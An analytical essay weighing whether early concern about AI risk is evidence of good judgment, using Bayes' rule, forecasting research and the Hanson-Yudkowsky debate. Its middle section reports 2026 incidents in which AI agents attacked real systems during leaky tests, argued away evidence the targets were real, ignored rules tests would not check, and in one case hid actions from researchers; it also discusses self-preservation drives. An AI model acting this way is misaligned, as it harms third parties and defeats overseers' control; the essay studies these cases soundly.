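# Having been early about AI risk as evidence of reliable judgment

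## What is the argument from having been early, and who makes it?

Some people were treating advanced artificial intelligence as one of the century's most important issues years before most experts and institutions did. AI has since become very important. Several writers now argue that because these people were early, their current opinions on how fast AI will advance, how dangerous it is, and what governments should do deserve extra weight. Dylan Matthews (2026), who started out on the other side, makes a version of this argument in *The AI people have been right a lot*. He looks back at an article he wrote as a journalist in 2015 and concludes that he got the matter badly wrong.

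### Matthews's change of mind

In the summer of 2015, Matthews went to Effective Altruism Global, a conference on Google's campus in Mountain View. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and explicit reasoning to try to work out how money and effort can do the most good. It grew up around the charity evaluator GiveWell, and at first its members cared mostly about global poverty. Many later took up farm animal suffering and the risk of global catastrophes, including AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, especially by acting against human intentions.

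Matthews knew the movement for its malaria nets and its campaigns for cage-free hens. At the conference he found a headline panel on AI takeover with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*; the computer scientist Stuart Russell; the AI safety researcher Nate Soares; and Elon Musk. Most of the attendees he talked to also wanted to discuss AI risk. They included Chris Olah, who was working on AI at Google, Amanda Askell, then a doctoral student in philosophy, and Buck Shlegeris, a software engineer at PayPal.

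He went home worried and said so in Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). He complained partly that technology workers dominated the movement, and that its computer scientists had talked one another into believing that the best way to save the world was to do computer science. Several attendees had called global poverty a "rounding error" by comparison.

The rest was about arithmetic. Bostrom had estimated that there could be 10^52 future human lives if people learn to travel between solar systems and emulate human brains in computers. *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (Matt Ball, 2021) reprints a passage in which attendees told Matthews that with so many lives at stake, even a minute chance of reducing AI risk beats any work on poverty. Matthews answered that this logic could be used to defend just about anything.

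Replies followed quickly. Scott Alexander's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) challenged the arithmetic. Carey (2015), in *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, thought problems with the facts and background research compromised major parts of the case. *Effective altruism is a big tent* (2015), written by members of the movement, was gentler and said effective altruists should take the criticisms seriously.

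The complaint about arithmetic still looks sound. Multiplying a tiny probability by an astronomical number of lives is a doubtful way to choose a cause, and nothing AI has done since 2015 makes it less doubtful. But the background assumption that powerful AI was too remote to bother with turned out to be wrong. Matthews now traces that assumption to two habits of mind. He took the silence of mainstream institutions as evidence, reasoning that if AI were such a big deal, computer scientists would be issuing joint statements as climate scientists do, and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He also thought of himself as a "grumpy empiricist" and distrusted anything that took many leaps of imagination. He could accept self-driving cars, which companies were already testing, but not a machine that could outsmart a person.

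He thinks he should have been open to the possibility that AI would improve quickly and reshape society, and that preparing for this was among the most important things a person could do. He does not think he should have adopted the exact views of the people he met, who disagreed with one another then and still do. But he also now trusts the community that predicted transformative AI over a decade ago "much, much more", and cites as evidence some recent forecasts from people in the same circles that came close to what happened.

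Matthews also has a stake in the matter, which he discloses. When he posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum on April 15, 2026, he worked for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a grant-maker that belongs to the community he praises. This is a reason to discount his general warmth a little, but not the facts he relies on, which anyone can look up. He also volunteers that an article with his name on it was wrong, which few people do.

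### The terms and the steps

The community Matthews means overlaps with the rationalist community, which formed in the 2000s around the blogs *Overcoming Bias* and *Less Wrong*. Writers on these blogs tried to correct their own biases and to reason as explicitly as they could, often using probabilities. The best known of them is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, names him and Bostrom as the two people most responsible for developing and popularising the worry about AI.

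An early mover here is someone who treated advanced AI as one of the century's most important issues before most experts and institutions did, roughly before 2015. The early call is the judgment that AI would matter enormously or be dangerous, made before that view was widely shared. A later question is one that remained unanswered after the early call came true, such as how likely a catastrophe is or which policy would help.

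A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. Deference means moving one's belief or action toward another person's view because that person holds it, without having checked the reasons. Suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, an early mover puts it at 50%, and the reader gives the early mover's number a fifth of the weight. Using a simple weighted average, the reader's new credence is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%. A reader who reaches 14% by studying the arguments and finding them good has not deferred.

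A track record is all of a person's past predictions and recommendations, right and wrong, compared with what happened. Some forecasters would apply the term only to numerical predictions that someone has scored. Very few public thinkers have a track record in that sense, and both admirers and critics of the people who were early about AI risk tend to use the term more loosely.

With these terms the argument comes out in five steps. Matthews does not number them, but his conclusion depends on all of them.

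1. Advanced AI has turned out to matter enormously.
2. Few people saw this in advance.
3. Seeing it took good judgment.
4. Good judgment lasts, and carries over from one question to another.
5. So the early movers' views on later questions deserve extra weight.

This argument is better than it may look. In the summer of 2015, OpenAI did not exist and nobody had invented the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. The people who were early had to rely on general reasoning and extrapolation, which sensible people distrust, and they were right on the main point.

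Some of them also built their careers on it. Olah went on to more or less found mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and to co-found the AI company Anthropic. Askell shapes the personality of Claude, Anthropic's model, and Shlegeris founded the safety research group Redwood Research. People who commit their careers to an idea have a strong reason to check their thinking first. But that commitment is better evidence of sincerity than of accuracy, since people have devoted careers to a great many ideas that came to nothing. Matthews also notes that Askell and Shlegeris only turned to AI safety full time a while after the conference.

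More impressive, to my mind's eye of a cautious outsider, is how badly the cautious outsider's usual method did.

That method is to wait for the relevant experts. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, gave it a fair trial, which he describes in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He first heard MIRI's ideas in 2007 and found them interesting, but almost nobody with relevant expertise endorsed them. He inferred that the experts must have strong counterarguments they were not bothering to state. By 2012 he had a guess at the main one: developers could build AI as a tool that answers questions, rather than as an agent that pursues goals.

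Karnofsky then went looking for expertise on AI risk. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and got to know people who worked on AI. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of seeming unserious, and had no particular reasons for dismissing them. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. But the book got a good deal of praise, Russell agreed that there was a real problem, and Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use his distinction between tools and agents. By early 2015 he had concluded that no academic field was the place to find expertise on AI risk, and that nobody had clearly put more thought into the subject than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI.

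Karnofsky reached this view long before AI's commercial success, so hindsight cannot explain it. If the experts had no considered opinion, their silence was not evidence against the early movers, and an outsider in 2015 had nobody obviously better to listen to. But in that case, the early movers deserve credit for looking at a problem others had not, rather than for judging it better than experts who had studied it and got it wrong. That is a real merit, but a narrower one than step 3 suggests.

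### Where the objections fall

Each step has its critics. The early prediction in step 1 had two parts, that AI would matter and that it might cause a catastrophe. AI has plainly come to matter, but the probability of catastrophe is still disputed. Step 2 may suffer from survivorship bias, the error of judging a group by its successful members because those who failed are no longer seen. Many people have made strange predictions about technology, and Matthews himself cites the Extropians, an earlier circle of futurists, as a case where speculation went badly wrong.

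Luck and boldness are the rival explanations to step 3. Garfinkel raises boldness against Yudkowsky, whose past predictions he finds dramatic and overconfident. Some early supporters also had poor reasons for their view. Most of the MIRI supporters Karnofsky met argued that MIRI's goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify donating, although MIRI itself rejected such arguments. Someone who backed AI safety on those grounds would have done so whether or not AI was about to advance rapidly, and so gets little credit for foresight.

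A critic of step 4 can say that skill at spotting a neglected technology may not help much with estimating a probability or drafting a law, and that noticing a problem takes a different talent from solving it. Step 5 can fail even if the other four steps hold. Many more people have now studied the question, and the early movers' arguments are public. A reader already persuaded by those arguments should not then give them extra weight because of who made them.

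### A person or a group, attention or belief

People use the argument for different purposes, and some apply it to one person. A commenter under Garfinkel's post wrote that Yudkowsky was the best person in the world to listen to on advanced AI and its risks from about 2004 to 2014, and probably in the top ten after that. But the commenter added that Bostrom had perhaps been slightly better, that Yudkowsky was overconfident both then and now, and that readers should move toward Yudkowsky's credences without adopting them. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with the forecaster behind a much-discussed AI scenario, covers how far his earlier forecast is a reason to trust the later one.

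Yudkowsky has made this argument about himself. In an online exchange with Paul Christiano, a researcher in alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend), he claimed that his early judgments of AI's importance had held up better than those of effective altruists outside his influence. He also credited Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, with bold predictions that proved correct. Hassabis had said that deep learning would work at all, and then that he could conquer the game of Go. Amodei had expected that simply making networks bigger would lead to something like GPT-3.

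The list is generous, but it is hard to defer to because three people on it who made good early calls disagree about whether to go ahead with building more capable AI. Hassabis and Amodei lead companies that are building it, while Yudkowsky, by Garfinkel's account, puts the chance that misaligned AI kills everyone at virtually 100%.

Matthews's version, which is about a group, has the same difficulty, and he grants that the community contains a vast amount of disagreement. A second difficulty is that the group includes people who joined later. One of the forecasters he praises is Leopold Aschenbrenner, for a report written in 2024, nine years after the conference. Extending trust from the people who made the early call to someone who joined their circles later also requires assuming that the community passes on its good judgment.

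Trusting someone can mean giving their ideas more attention or holding a higher credence in what they say. Matthews's language suggests the second, but his examples mostly fit the first. He would once have dismissed predictions of 30% annual economic growth outright. He now regards them with "extreme skepticism", and he still does not think such growth is the most likely outcome. He compares the early movers to a historian with an eccentric theory of the Russian Revolution, whose colleagues might call him crazy but never a fool. In Open Philanthropy's document, Karnofsky similarly resolved to spend more time investigating odd ideas that had caught the attention of effective altruists, but he remained unwilling to bet on any he had not investigated.

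One good early call may be enough to earn someone a hearing, since listening takes little effort. For a funder or a legislator, the stronger version of the argument matters more, because they often have to decide how to act, and a 5% risk of catastrophe requires different decisions from a 90% risk.

Finally, people who make the argument differ over which questions it covers. A modest user of it would trust the early movers only on questions close to the one they got right, such as how fast AI will improve. Matthews also trusts them on AI policy. One reader of his essay on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed extending the same trust to researchers who think AI systems might have welfare that matters morally. None of the four researchers that reader named is among the people Matthews recalls from the 2015 conference.

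## What exactly were the early movers right about?

The early warnings about AI risk combined several claims that can be true or false independently. Someone could expect AI to transform the world and think the result would be wonderful, or expect machines to misbehave and think engineers would fix the problem. As of December 2026, some of these claims have held up much better than others.

| Claim | Status in December 2026 |
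|---|---|
| AI would become one of the century's most important technologies | True |
| This would happen within decades | True in that loose form; exact dates varied widely |
| AI would arrive by a particular technical route | Mostly wrong among those who worried about danger; right among the pioneers of deep learning |
| AI systems would sometimes act against their developers' intentions | True |
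| This could end in catastrophe | Open, because the dispute is over how likely it is |
| Particular remedies would work | Open |

### Importance, timing and method

Hardly anyone still disputes that AI matters enormously. Matthews notes that Aschenbrenner's 2024 report, which drew skepticism at the time, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, while actual investment was heading for $650–700 billion. Some of that money may be wasted. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, compares the mood among investors to the dotcom boom of the 1990s. But the internet survived the crash that followed, and AI would presumably survive one too.

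The claim about timing has held up only loosely. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) found that predicted dates for human-level AI varied widely and that experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts. It concluded that such dates contain little useful information. When guesses are spread that widely, a few will land near the truth regardless of what the guessers know, so an early mover who named a year close to correct earns little extra credit for it.

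The people who worried early about AI were least accurate in predicting how it would be built. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) is a good record of what two of them expected. It collects blog posts that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson exchanged in 2008, along with their in-person debate from 2011. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

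Yudkowsky held that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, the basic design of a mind, and that architecture depends mostly on deep insights. His standard example was the Bayes net, which represents causes and effects as a network of probabilities. In 2011 he guessed that researchers needed about ten more insights of that size. He thought a well-designed mind would then learn with less data and computation than a person needs, so a small team could get it started.

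Hanson thought a mind's content mattered more than its architecture. In his view, a mind is powerful because it holds many useful facts, routines and strategies, just as New York is powerful because of all that goes on there rather than its street plan.

Today's systems look more like Hanson's picture. Developers first train a model to imitate a large fraction of everything anyone has ever digitised, as Bengio explains in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, and then adjust it by trial and error. But Hanson did not predict this either. He was sympathetic to Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand, and he took seriously the idea that software copies of human brains would take off. Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than the view he had defended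 against Hanson implied.

Matthews says that most computer scientists did not anticipate the success of deep learning, or at least not how far it would scale. This is a fair excuse for the early movers' failure to anticipate it, since they did no worse than the profession. But it also means that Yudkowsky, for one, was right about AI's importance without having a correct account of how AI would come about.

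A different group was right about the method, deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on it.

### What the 2026 incidents establish

The early movers also expected AI systems to sometimes act against their developers' intentions, and this has happened. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, an unusually detailed account of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

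All four took place during tests of hacking ability. An outside partner had built exercises in which a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine. Each model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The models searched for the information on the internet and attacked real systems there.

In July, Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written in their step-by-step reasoning that their surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic accepted that they believed this. By September it had changed its mind, and it now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue the task.

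Two experiments on the most worrying model, Claude Mythos 5, support this. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model the same outputs without the preceding history, the copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. When the researchers reran the episode with clearer evidence that the targets were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. Another model stopped once it realised that its surroundings were real, though in most reruns it kept going.

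LeCun rejects this reading of the year's events. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he discussed several incidents, including one in July when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. He said the agents had done exactly what people asked of them, and blamed sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) that were "leaky and horribly designed".

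He is partly right. Anthropic itself believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. But internet access explains only how a model could reach a real company, not why it argued away the evidence that it had done so. Anthropic neither wanted nor asked for that behaviour, which is the sort of thing the early movers predicted.

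These incidents do little to settle the catastrophic claim. Anthropic found that each one involved a single copy of a model working on its assigned exercise, with no sign of further goals, coordination with other agents or attempts to evade oversight. The investigators then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The kind of catastrophe the early movers feared would require a system that keeps pursuing something at odds with human interests and is capable enough to defeat the people trying to stop it. Someone who puts the chance of that at 2% and someone who puts it at 60% could both have expected a few reckless test runs by now.

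There are reasons to be somewhat more worried than this suggests. Anthropic was investigating its own products, although it has also engaged METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to conduct an independent inquiry. Other incidents also went further. Hinton points out that the agents in the Hugging Face attack worked together and hid what they had done from human researchers (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). A system would probably need both abilities to cause a catastrophe, so learning that current agents have them is a reason to raise one's estimate of the risk a little. But Bengio describes the summer's incidents as agents breaking out of a test environment to cheat on a task, and such agents are still well short of ones that nobody can stop.

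### Were they right for the reasons they gave?

Someone who was right by accident is a poor guide to the next question, so the early movers' reasons need checking as well as their conclusions.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to do this in 2014 for five famous predictions about AI. One of their comparisons is a reason for caution about judging forecasters by how sound they seem at the time. The scientists who planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI began as a field, had the relevant credentials and expected rapid progress. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was a hostile outsider who thought the field was on the wrong track. The Dartmouth group should have been more reliable by all reasonable measures, but its forecast was wildly inaccurate and Dreyfus was prescient.

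The most important prediction here comes from a 2008 paper on "AI drives" by Steve Omohundro, who had a background in mathematics and machine learning. He imagined a superintelligent computer programmed only to play good chess. More hardware and better software would each help it play better. It couldn't play if somebody switched it off, and it would play worse if somebody changed its goal. The computer would therefore have reason to gather resources, improve itself, and protect itself and its goal, although nobody had programmed it to do so. Omohundro argued that AI designs in general would develop such drives.

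Armstrong and colleagues split this into a weak claim, that an AI *could* end up with these drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely *would*. They judged the weak claim nearly certain because each step makes the machine better at its task and is therefore consistent with its original programming.

The strong claim needs extra assumptions, and they listed several:

- AIs would have to differ from people in their motives. Plenty of people have goals and still turn their backs on high-powered careers or make no effort to become more rational.
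- A machine would have to gain more than it lost by turning itself into a strict maximiser of some numerical goal. In theory, others can exploit an agent that is not a maximiser. But people are not maximisers and mostly get by, and a machine that made the change might irrevocably lose things it valued.
- The machine would have to want resources so strongly that it took them at the cost of human lives. Armstrong and colleagues called this plausible but unproven.

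They reached the same split verdict on a broader thesis, defended by Yudkowsky and others, that AIs would behave dangerously unless their makers programmed them exceptionally well. They did credit its defenders with being able to point to a flaw in every easy fix that critics proposed.

The reviewers were sympathetic, and Sotala also wrote a summary of the dispute for the Hanson and Yudkowsky book. In 2014, after going through the arguments closely, they found a sound case that AI could be dangerous but an incomplete case that it would be.

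The early reasons for worrying about AI only partly match Bengio's hypotheses about why recent models have misbehaved. He suggests that models imitate text written by people who were pursuing their own goals, that trial-and-error training then rewards whatever scores well, including flattery, and that some goals, such as staying in operation, help achieve almost any other goal. The last of these is nearly the same as Omohundro's argument, and Hinton also makes it when he warns that an AI may derive dangerous subgoals from harmless instructions. Omohundro's argument does not, however, involve imitation.

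Anthropic's incidents fit the old argument less well. Its investigators describe something like an employee who is determined to finish a job and talks himself out of every objection. They did not find a model accumulating power for later use. When they looked for milder versions of the behavior in these incidents during Mythos 5's training, the most common kind was the model reasoning that it could ignore a rule because the tests would not check it, which made up 42% of the flagged episodes. They could not find a single root cause.

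Yudkowsky's own mechanism is still untested. In 2008 he expected researchers with shallow insight to build an AI that would rewrite itself haphazardly. Its values might drift as it did so, then become permanent once it was clever enough to protect them. The faults in today's models instead appeared while people were still training them. But he also wrote that testing alone could not guarantee that a system had taken on the intended values, and that claim looks very good now. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and the company says that catching every failure in advance is an unsolved problem.

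I think the early movers were right in outline. A system that pursues a goal hard enough will override things the goal leaves out, and its makers may not notice beforehand. Most of the early movers' more detailed claims were wrong or have not yet been tested. Their general warnings therefore deserve to be taken seriously, but any forecast that depends on their particular picture of how an AI would change or seize control calls for much more caution.

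### Catastrophe and remedies

Nobody has a track record on the probability of an AI catastrophe. None has happened so far, but that is very weak evidence against the risk, because the people who fear a catastrophe mostly expect it from systems more capable than today's.

Estimates of the risk still differ widely. The psychologist Steven Pinker has been sceptical of AI doom since at least 2018, and in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) he disagrees with Scott Alexander, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Alexander also co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In one of its endings, an AI waits until its makers believe it is safe, brings about an age of plenty, and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons. None of this year's events would make Pinker's scepticism or Alexander's estimate untenable.

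The remedies are no more settled. Nobody has built the "Friendly AI" that Yudkowsky wanted in 2008, whose designers could guarantee that its values would survive a billion rounds of self-modification. The designers would have the machine work out what humanity as a whole would endorse on reflection, rather than write in their own values.

Developers now take the more modest approach of rewarding good behaviour during training, and this helps. Anthropic took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 that averaged about 5.2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better. After further training with a wider set of alignment exercises, it averaged about 2.8. The released version, which had gone without those exercises, averaged about 4.1. But the company still calls this "unsettled science". Bengio was blunter in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September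 2026), saying that AI companies "offer no convincing technical solutions". According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, Hinton and Paul Christiano sounded no happier about alignment when they lectured in Toronto in November.

### People who were all early

The early movers have never agreed on what would follow if AI turned out to be important. In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky both took advanced AI seriously, but they spent weeks arguing about how suddenly it would arrive.

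Yudkowsky thought that an AI would eventually become capable of sustained self-improvement and then outpace the rest of the world. He thought this might take a week, but said his argument would still hold if it took two years. His favourite evidence was that the human brain has almost the same layout as a chimpanzee's, yet a few changes since the two lines split were enough for humans to dominate the planet.

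Hanson replied that a single machine would have to outgrow the whole world economy, which he estimated would take about twenty orders of magnitude of growth. Yudkowsky said this was too much growth for one week. He pictured some years of work to bring an AI to the critical point, and then two to six orders of magnitude of growth before it had nanotechnology.

Hanson's own evidence was economic history. He counted only three great jumps in the growth rate, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. In the last two, the pioneers gained only a moderate lead because others copied or traded with them. He also cited Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computer tools to make better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand professionals. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and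 the team dispersed without taking over anything.

Still, Hanson said in 2011 that there was a chance Yudkowsky was right, that somebody ought to be working on the problem, and that Yudkowsky looked like a good candidate. They differed about the probability. So far, large companies have developed AI at vast expense, and nobody has built it in a basement, which favours Hanson. But Yudkowsky's prediction was about what happens once AI can improve itself without help. Kennedy reports that Hinton thinks that stage is close, but neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky can claim to have won the argument until AI reaches it.

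Ray Kurzweil was earlier than either of them, and he was optimistic. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he projected the exponential growth of computing far into the future, and his forecasts for 2009 held up fairly well. In his scenario, people eventually merge with machines until the line between human and artificial intelligence disappears. Armstrong and colleagues inferred from it a prediction that ordinary social ties would hold together a mixed society of humans and AIs, but they noted that other researchers expect an AI's mind to be far too alien for that. If Kurzweil's foresight about computing is a reason to trust his judgment about AI, it is a reason for optimism.

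The pioneers of deep learning are just as divided. Asked in November 2026 whether AI might exterminate mankind, Hinton told Kennedy there was "a significant chance of that". Bengio told the Security Council that loss of control of AI is one of three global threats, alongside catastrophic misuse and concentration of power, but said the future "remains uncertain and debated".

LeCun told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He gave a reason in Seoul in October, saying that AI develops gradually and in many fields at once, so no superhuman machine can suddenly appear and rule mankind (Park Ji-eun, 2026, in the Korean-language *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*). Hanson made a similar argument to Yudkowsky in 2008.

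Hinton, Bengio and LeCun won their prize for the same method. If an admirer of the early movers excludes LeCun because he was early about the method and not about its dangers, then being early about the method can't count for Hinton and Bengio either. Their warnings have to rest on something else, such as their arguments or their knowledge of the technology.

Having been early is therefore no help in choosing between people who were all early. Suppose a reader wants a probability of catastrophe and averages three estimates: Yudkowsky's, at nearly 100%; that of Alexander, who was already arguing with Matthews about AI risk in 2015, at about 27%, the middle of his range; and LeCun's, at roughly zero. The average is about 42%, or about 13% without Yudkowsky. If the reader doubles the weight of everyone who made a correct early call, all three weights double and the average of the three is still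 about 42%.

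## Does one correct early call show judgment, luck or boldness?

Someone who said in 2010 that AI would be among the century's most important technologies may have had good judgment, but a lucky guesser or someone who likes dramatic claims could have said the same. The correct call can still change the odds that the person is a good judge. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the change.

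### What one call does to the odds

Bayes' rule is easiest to use in the form of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is.

In an invented example, 1,000 people thought about the future of technology before 2015, and 100 of them were good judges. Of the good judges, 20% made the early call, compared with 2% of the others. That means 20 good judges and 18 others made the call, so someone who made it has a 53% chance (20/38) of being a good judge. Bayes' rule gives the same result, since multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 9 by the likelihood ratio of 10 (20% divided by 2%) gives odds of 10 to 9.

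The large increase from 10% to 53% is the best argument for listening to people who were early. Even so, nearly half the people who made the call are not good judges, because 90% of the people at the start were not.

Now suppose another 100 of the 1,000 are bold. They embrace dramatic claims of all kinds, so they also make this one 20% of the time. The good judges haven't changed, but they now make up only 20 of the 56 people who were right, or 36%. Another 36% were bold, and the other 29% were lucky.

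Finally, suppose everyone takes a separate forecasting test, such as a year of questions about elections and prices, and 60% of good judges, 10% of bold people and 20% of everyone else pass.

| | People | Make the early call | Also pass the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good judges | 100 | 20 | 12 |
| Bold people | 100 | 20 | 2 |
| Everyone else | 800 | 16 | 3.2 |
| Good judges' share | 10% | 36% | 70% |

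Someone who made the call and passed the test has a 70% chance of being a good judge, compared with 21% for someone who made the call and failed the test. The test is so useful because bold people do as well as good judges on the dramatic question but do badly on ordinary ones.

A second dramatic success would help much less. Suppose the same people face another, unrelated question of this kind, and each group makes the correct call at the same rate as before. On average, about four good judges and four bold people will get both right, but only a third of a person from everyone else. Luck is now an unlikely explanation, but good judgment and boldness are still equally likely, at 48% each. An admirer who lists more bold successes is therefore giving evidence against luck, but not against boldness.

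An early call can be good evidence of judgment even if few sensible people made it. Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2022), in *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders*, give an example in which 50% of able people succeed at something and 5% of less able people do. If the two groups are equally large, someone who succeeds has a 91% chance of being able. This probability depends on the ratio between the two success rates, so it would be the same if the rates were 2% and 0.2%.

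An early call would count against someone's judgment if good judges were less likely than other people to make it. In the example with bold people, 36 of the 900 people who are not good judges made the call, or 4%. If only 3% of good judges had made it because they were more cautious, the call would lower the chance that someone is a good judge from 10% to about 8%. Nobody knows the real percentages for AI, but researchers have studied whether good forecasters are that much more reluctant to predict extraordinary things.

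### Success as evidence of a method

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether a theory earns more credit for predicting a fact than for fitting one that was already known. Patrick Maher's 1988 answer is the best philosophical basis for treating a correct prediction as evidence about the person who made it, and so for trusting people who were early.

Maher imagined someone tossing a coin 100 times. One person writes down all 100 results in advance, and the first 99 are correct. Another person watches 99 tosses, copies down the results, and adds a guess about the last. Both lists match the first 99 tosses, yet almost anyone would bet on the first person's final entry and regard the second person's as no better than a guess. Maher's explanation is that the first person's success is evidence of a reliable method for predicting the coin, even if nobody else knows the method. The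 second person's list would have matched the first 99 tosses however they had landed.

Anyone can explain in 2026 why AI was bound to matter. Whatever method led someone to say so in 2005 deserves some credit, because it gave the right answer before the answer was known.

But the person in Maher's example got 99 tosses right. Someone who can foresee coin tosses gets every one right and a guesser gets half right, so each success has a likelihood ratio of only 2. If one person in a million has this power, a single correct toss raises the chance that they have it to two in a million, and it takes 20 in a row to raise it to about 50%. Foreseeing the importance of AI was much harder than calling a coin toss, and good judgment is more common than clairvoyance, so the early call is stronger evidence than one correct toss, but it is still only one success.

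The prediction that AI would matter enormously was also vague, so plenty of wrong methods could produce it. For example, Yudkowsky reached it in 2008 partly through a theory of deep insights that doesn't describe how today's systems came about. Dmitri Mendeleev, Maher's example from the history of science, made more specific predictions. He used his periodic table to predict undiscovered elements, including one with an atomic weight of about 68 and a density of about 5.9. Gallium, discovered in 1875, has an atomic weight of 69.7 and a density of 5.9. Very few wrong methods would have produced both numbers.

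Colin Howson and Allan Franklin objected to Maher in 1991, arguing that how or when a scientist came up with a hypothesis makes no difference to how well the evidence supports it. In their view, two people who know the same hypothesis and the same evidence should reach the same verdict, whether the evidence came before or after the hypothesis.

This objection has considerable force for the parts of the early case that anyone can now inspect. The person in Maher's story offers no theory of the coin, so an observer has only their record of success to judge by. Omohundro published his argument about AI drives in 2008, and a reader can check its steps without considering who wrote it or when. Maher's point still holds where the reader can't check the argument, or where the published argument doesn't reach the conclusion, as with the probability of catastrophe. People get from "this could happen"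 to "this has a 50% chance of happening" by something like intuition, and a record of success is almost the only evidence of whether their intuition is any good.

### When a correct call counts against the caller

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, concluded that correctly predicting an extraordinary event, such as a product becoming a huge hit, can be a sign of poor forecasting ability. They derived this result from a formal model, then compared it with two laboratory experiments and with the forecasts of professional economists.

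The model depends on extreme outcomes being rare. A forecaster who uses all the available information, including this rarity, will rarely predict one. Fang explains in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that people who overreact to signals make such predictions more often. They therefore also make more of the correct ones.

A toy version with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Each new product has a score for its eventual success. The scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0, and the roughly 2% of products that score above 2 count as hits. Before each launch, a forecaster receives a tip equal to the product's score plus random noise with three times the variance of the scores. Only a quarter of the variation in the tips comes from the products, so the best forecast is a quarter of the tip.

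A credulous forecaster takes each tip at face value and predicts a hit whenever the tip exceeds 2, which happens about 16% of the time. A careful forecaster divides each tip by four, and so predicts a hit only when the tip exceeds 8, which happens about three times in 100,000. When a hit occurs, the credulous forecaster has predicted it more than half the time, and the careful one almost never has. Prizes for spotting hits will therefore go almost entirely to credulous forecasters, even though their average squared error is 3, compared with 0.75 for careful ones.

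The laboratory results fitted the model. In a 2013 interview, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell said that participants who made wild bets that paid off were on average the worst predictors, though people remembered them for their hits. He also thought that personality explained the wild predictions in the laboratory.

Denrell and Fang studied three years of quarterly predictions of interest rates and inflation from the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists. The analyst who correctly predicted the most unusual events, six, also had the worst overall accuracy, missing the actual outcomes by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other experts. The forecasters who stayed closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate.

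Sung Won Sohn came closest in the last period of the data. He was one of the few forecasters to predict high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans, which he took as a sign that people had money to spend. In the previous two periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

An unsigned post on the investors' blog Daily Speculations reports that Denrell and Fang counted a forecast as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the panel's average prediction. They then looked at how often each forecaster had made an extreme forecast when the outcome was also extreme. Forecasters who had done so more often tended to have larger average errors, with a correlation of 0.53, which is fairly strong for data about people.

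### How far the forecasting result reaches

The blog post was hostile, but its criticism of the data is fair. They run only from mid-2002 to mid-2005, and a forecaster whose temperament happened to suit those years might have looked very different in a longer sample. The post is less convincing when it argues that the correlation proves little because anyone who often strays from the average is bound to have large errors. When the outcome is extreme, an extreme forecast in the right direction usually reduces a person's average error. If people with many such successes still had large errors, they must have missed badly at other times.

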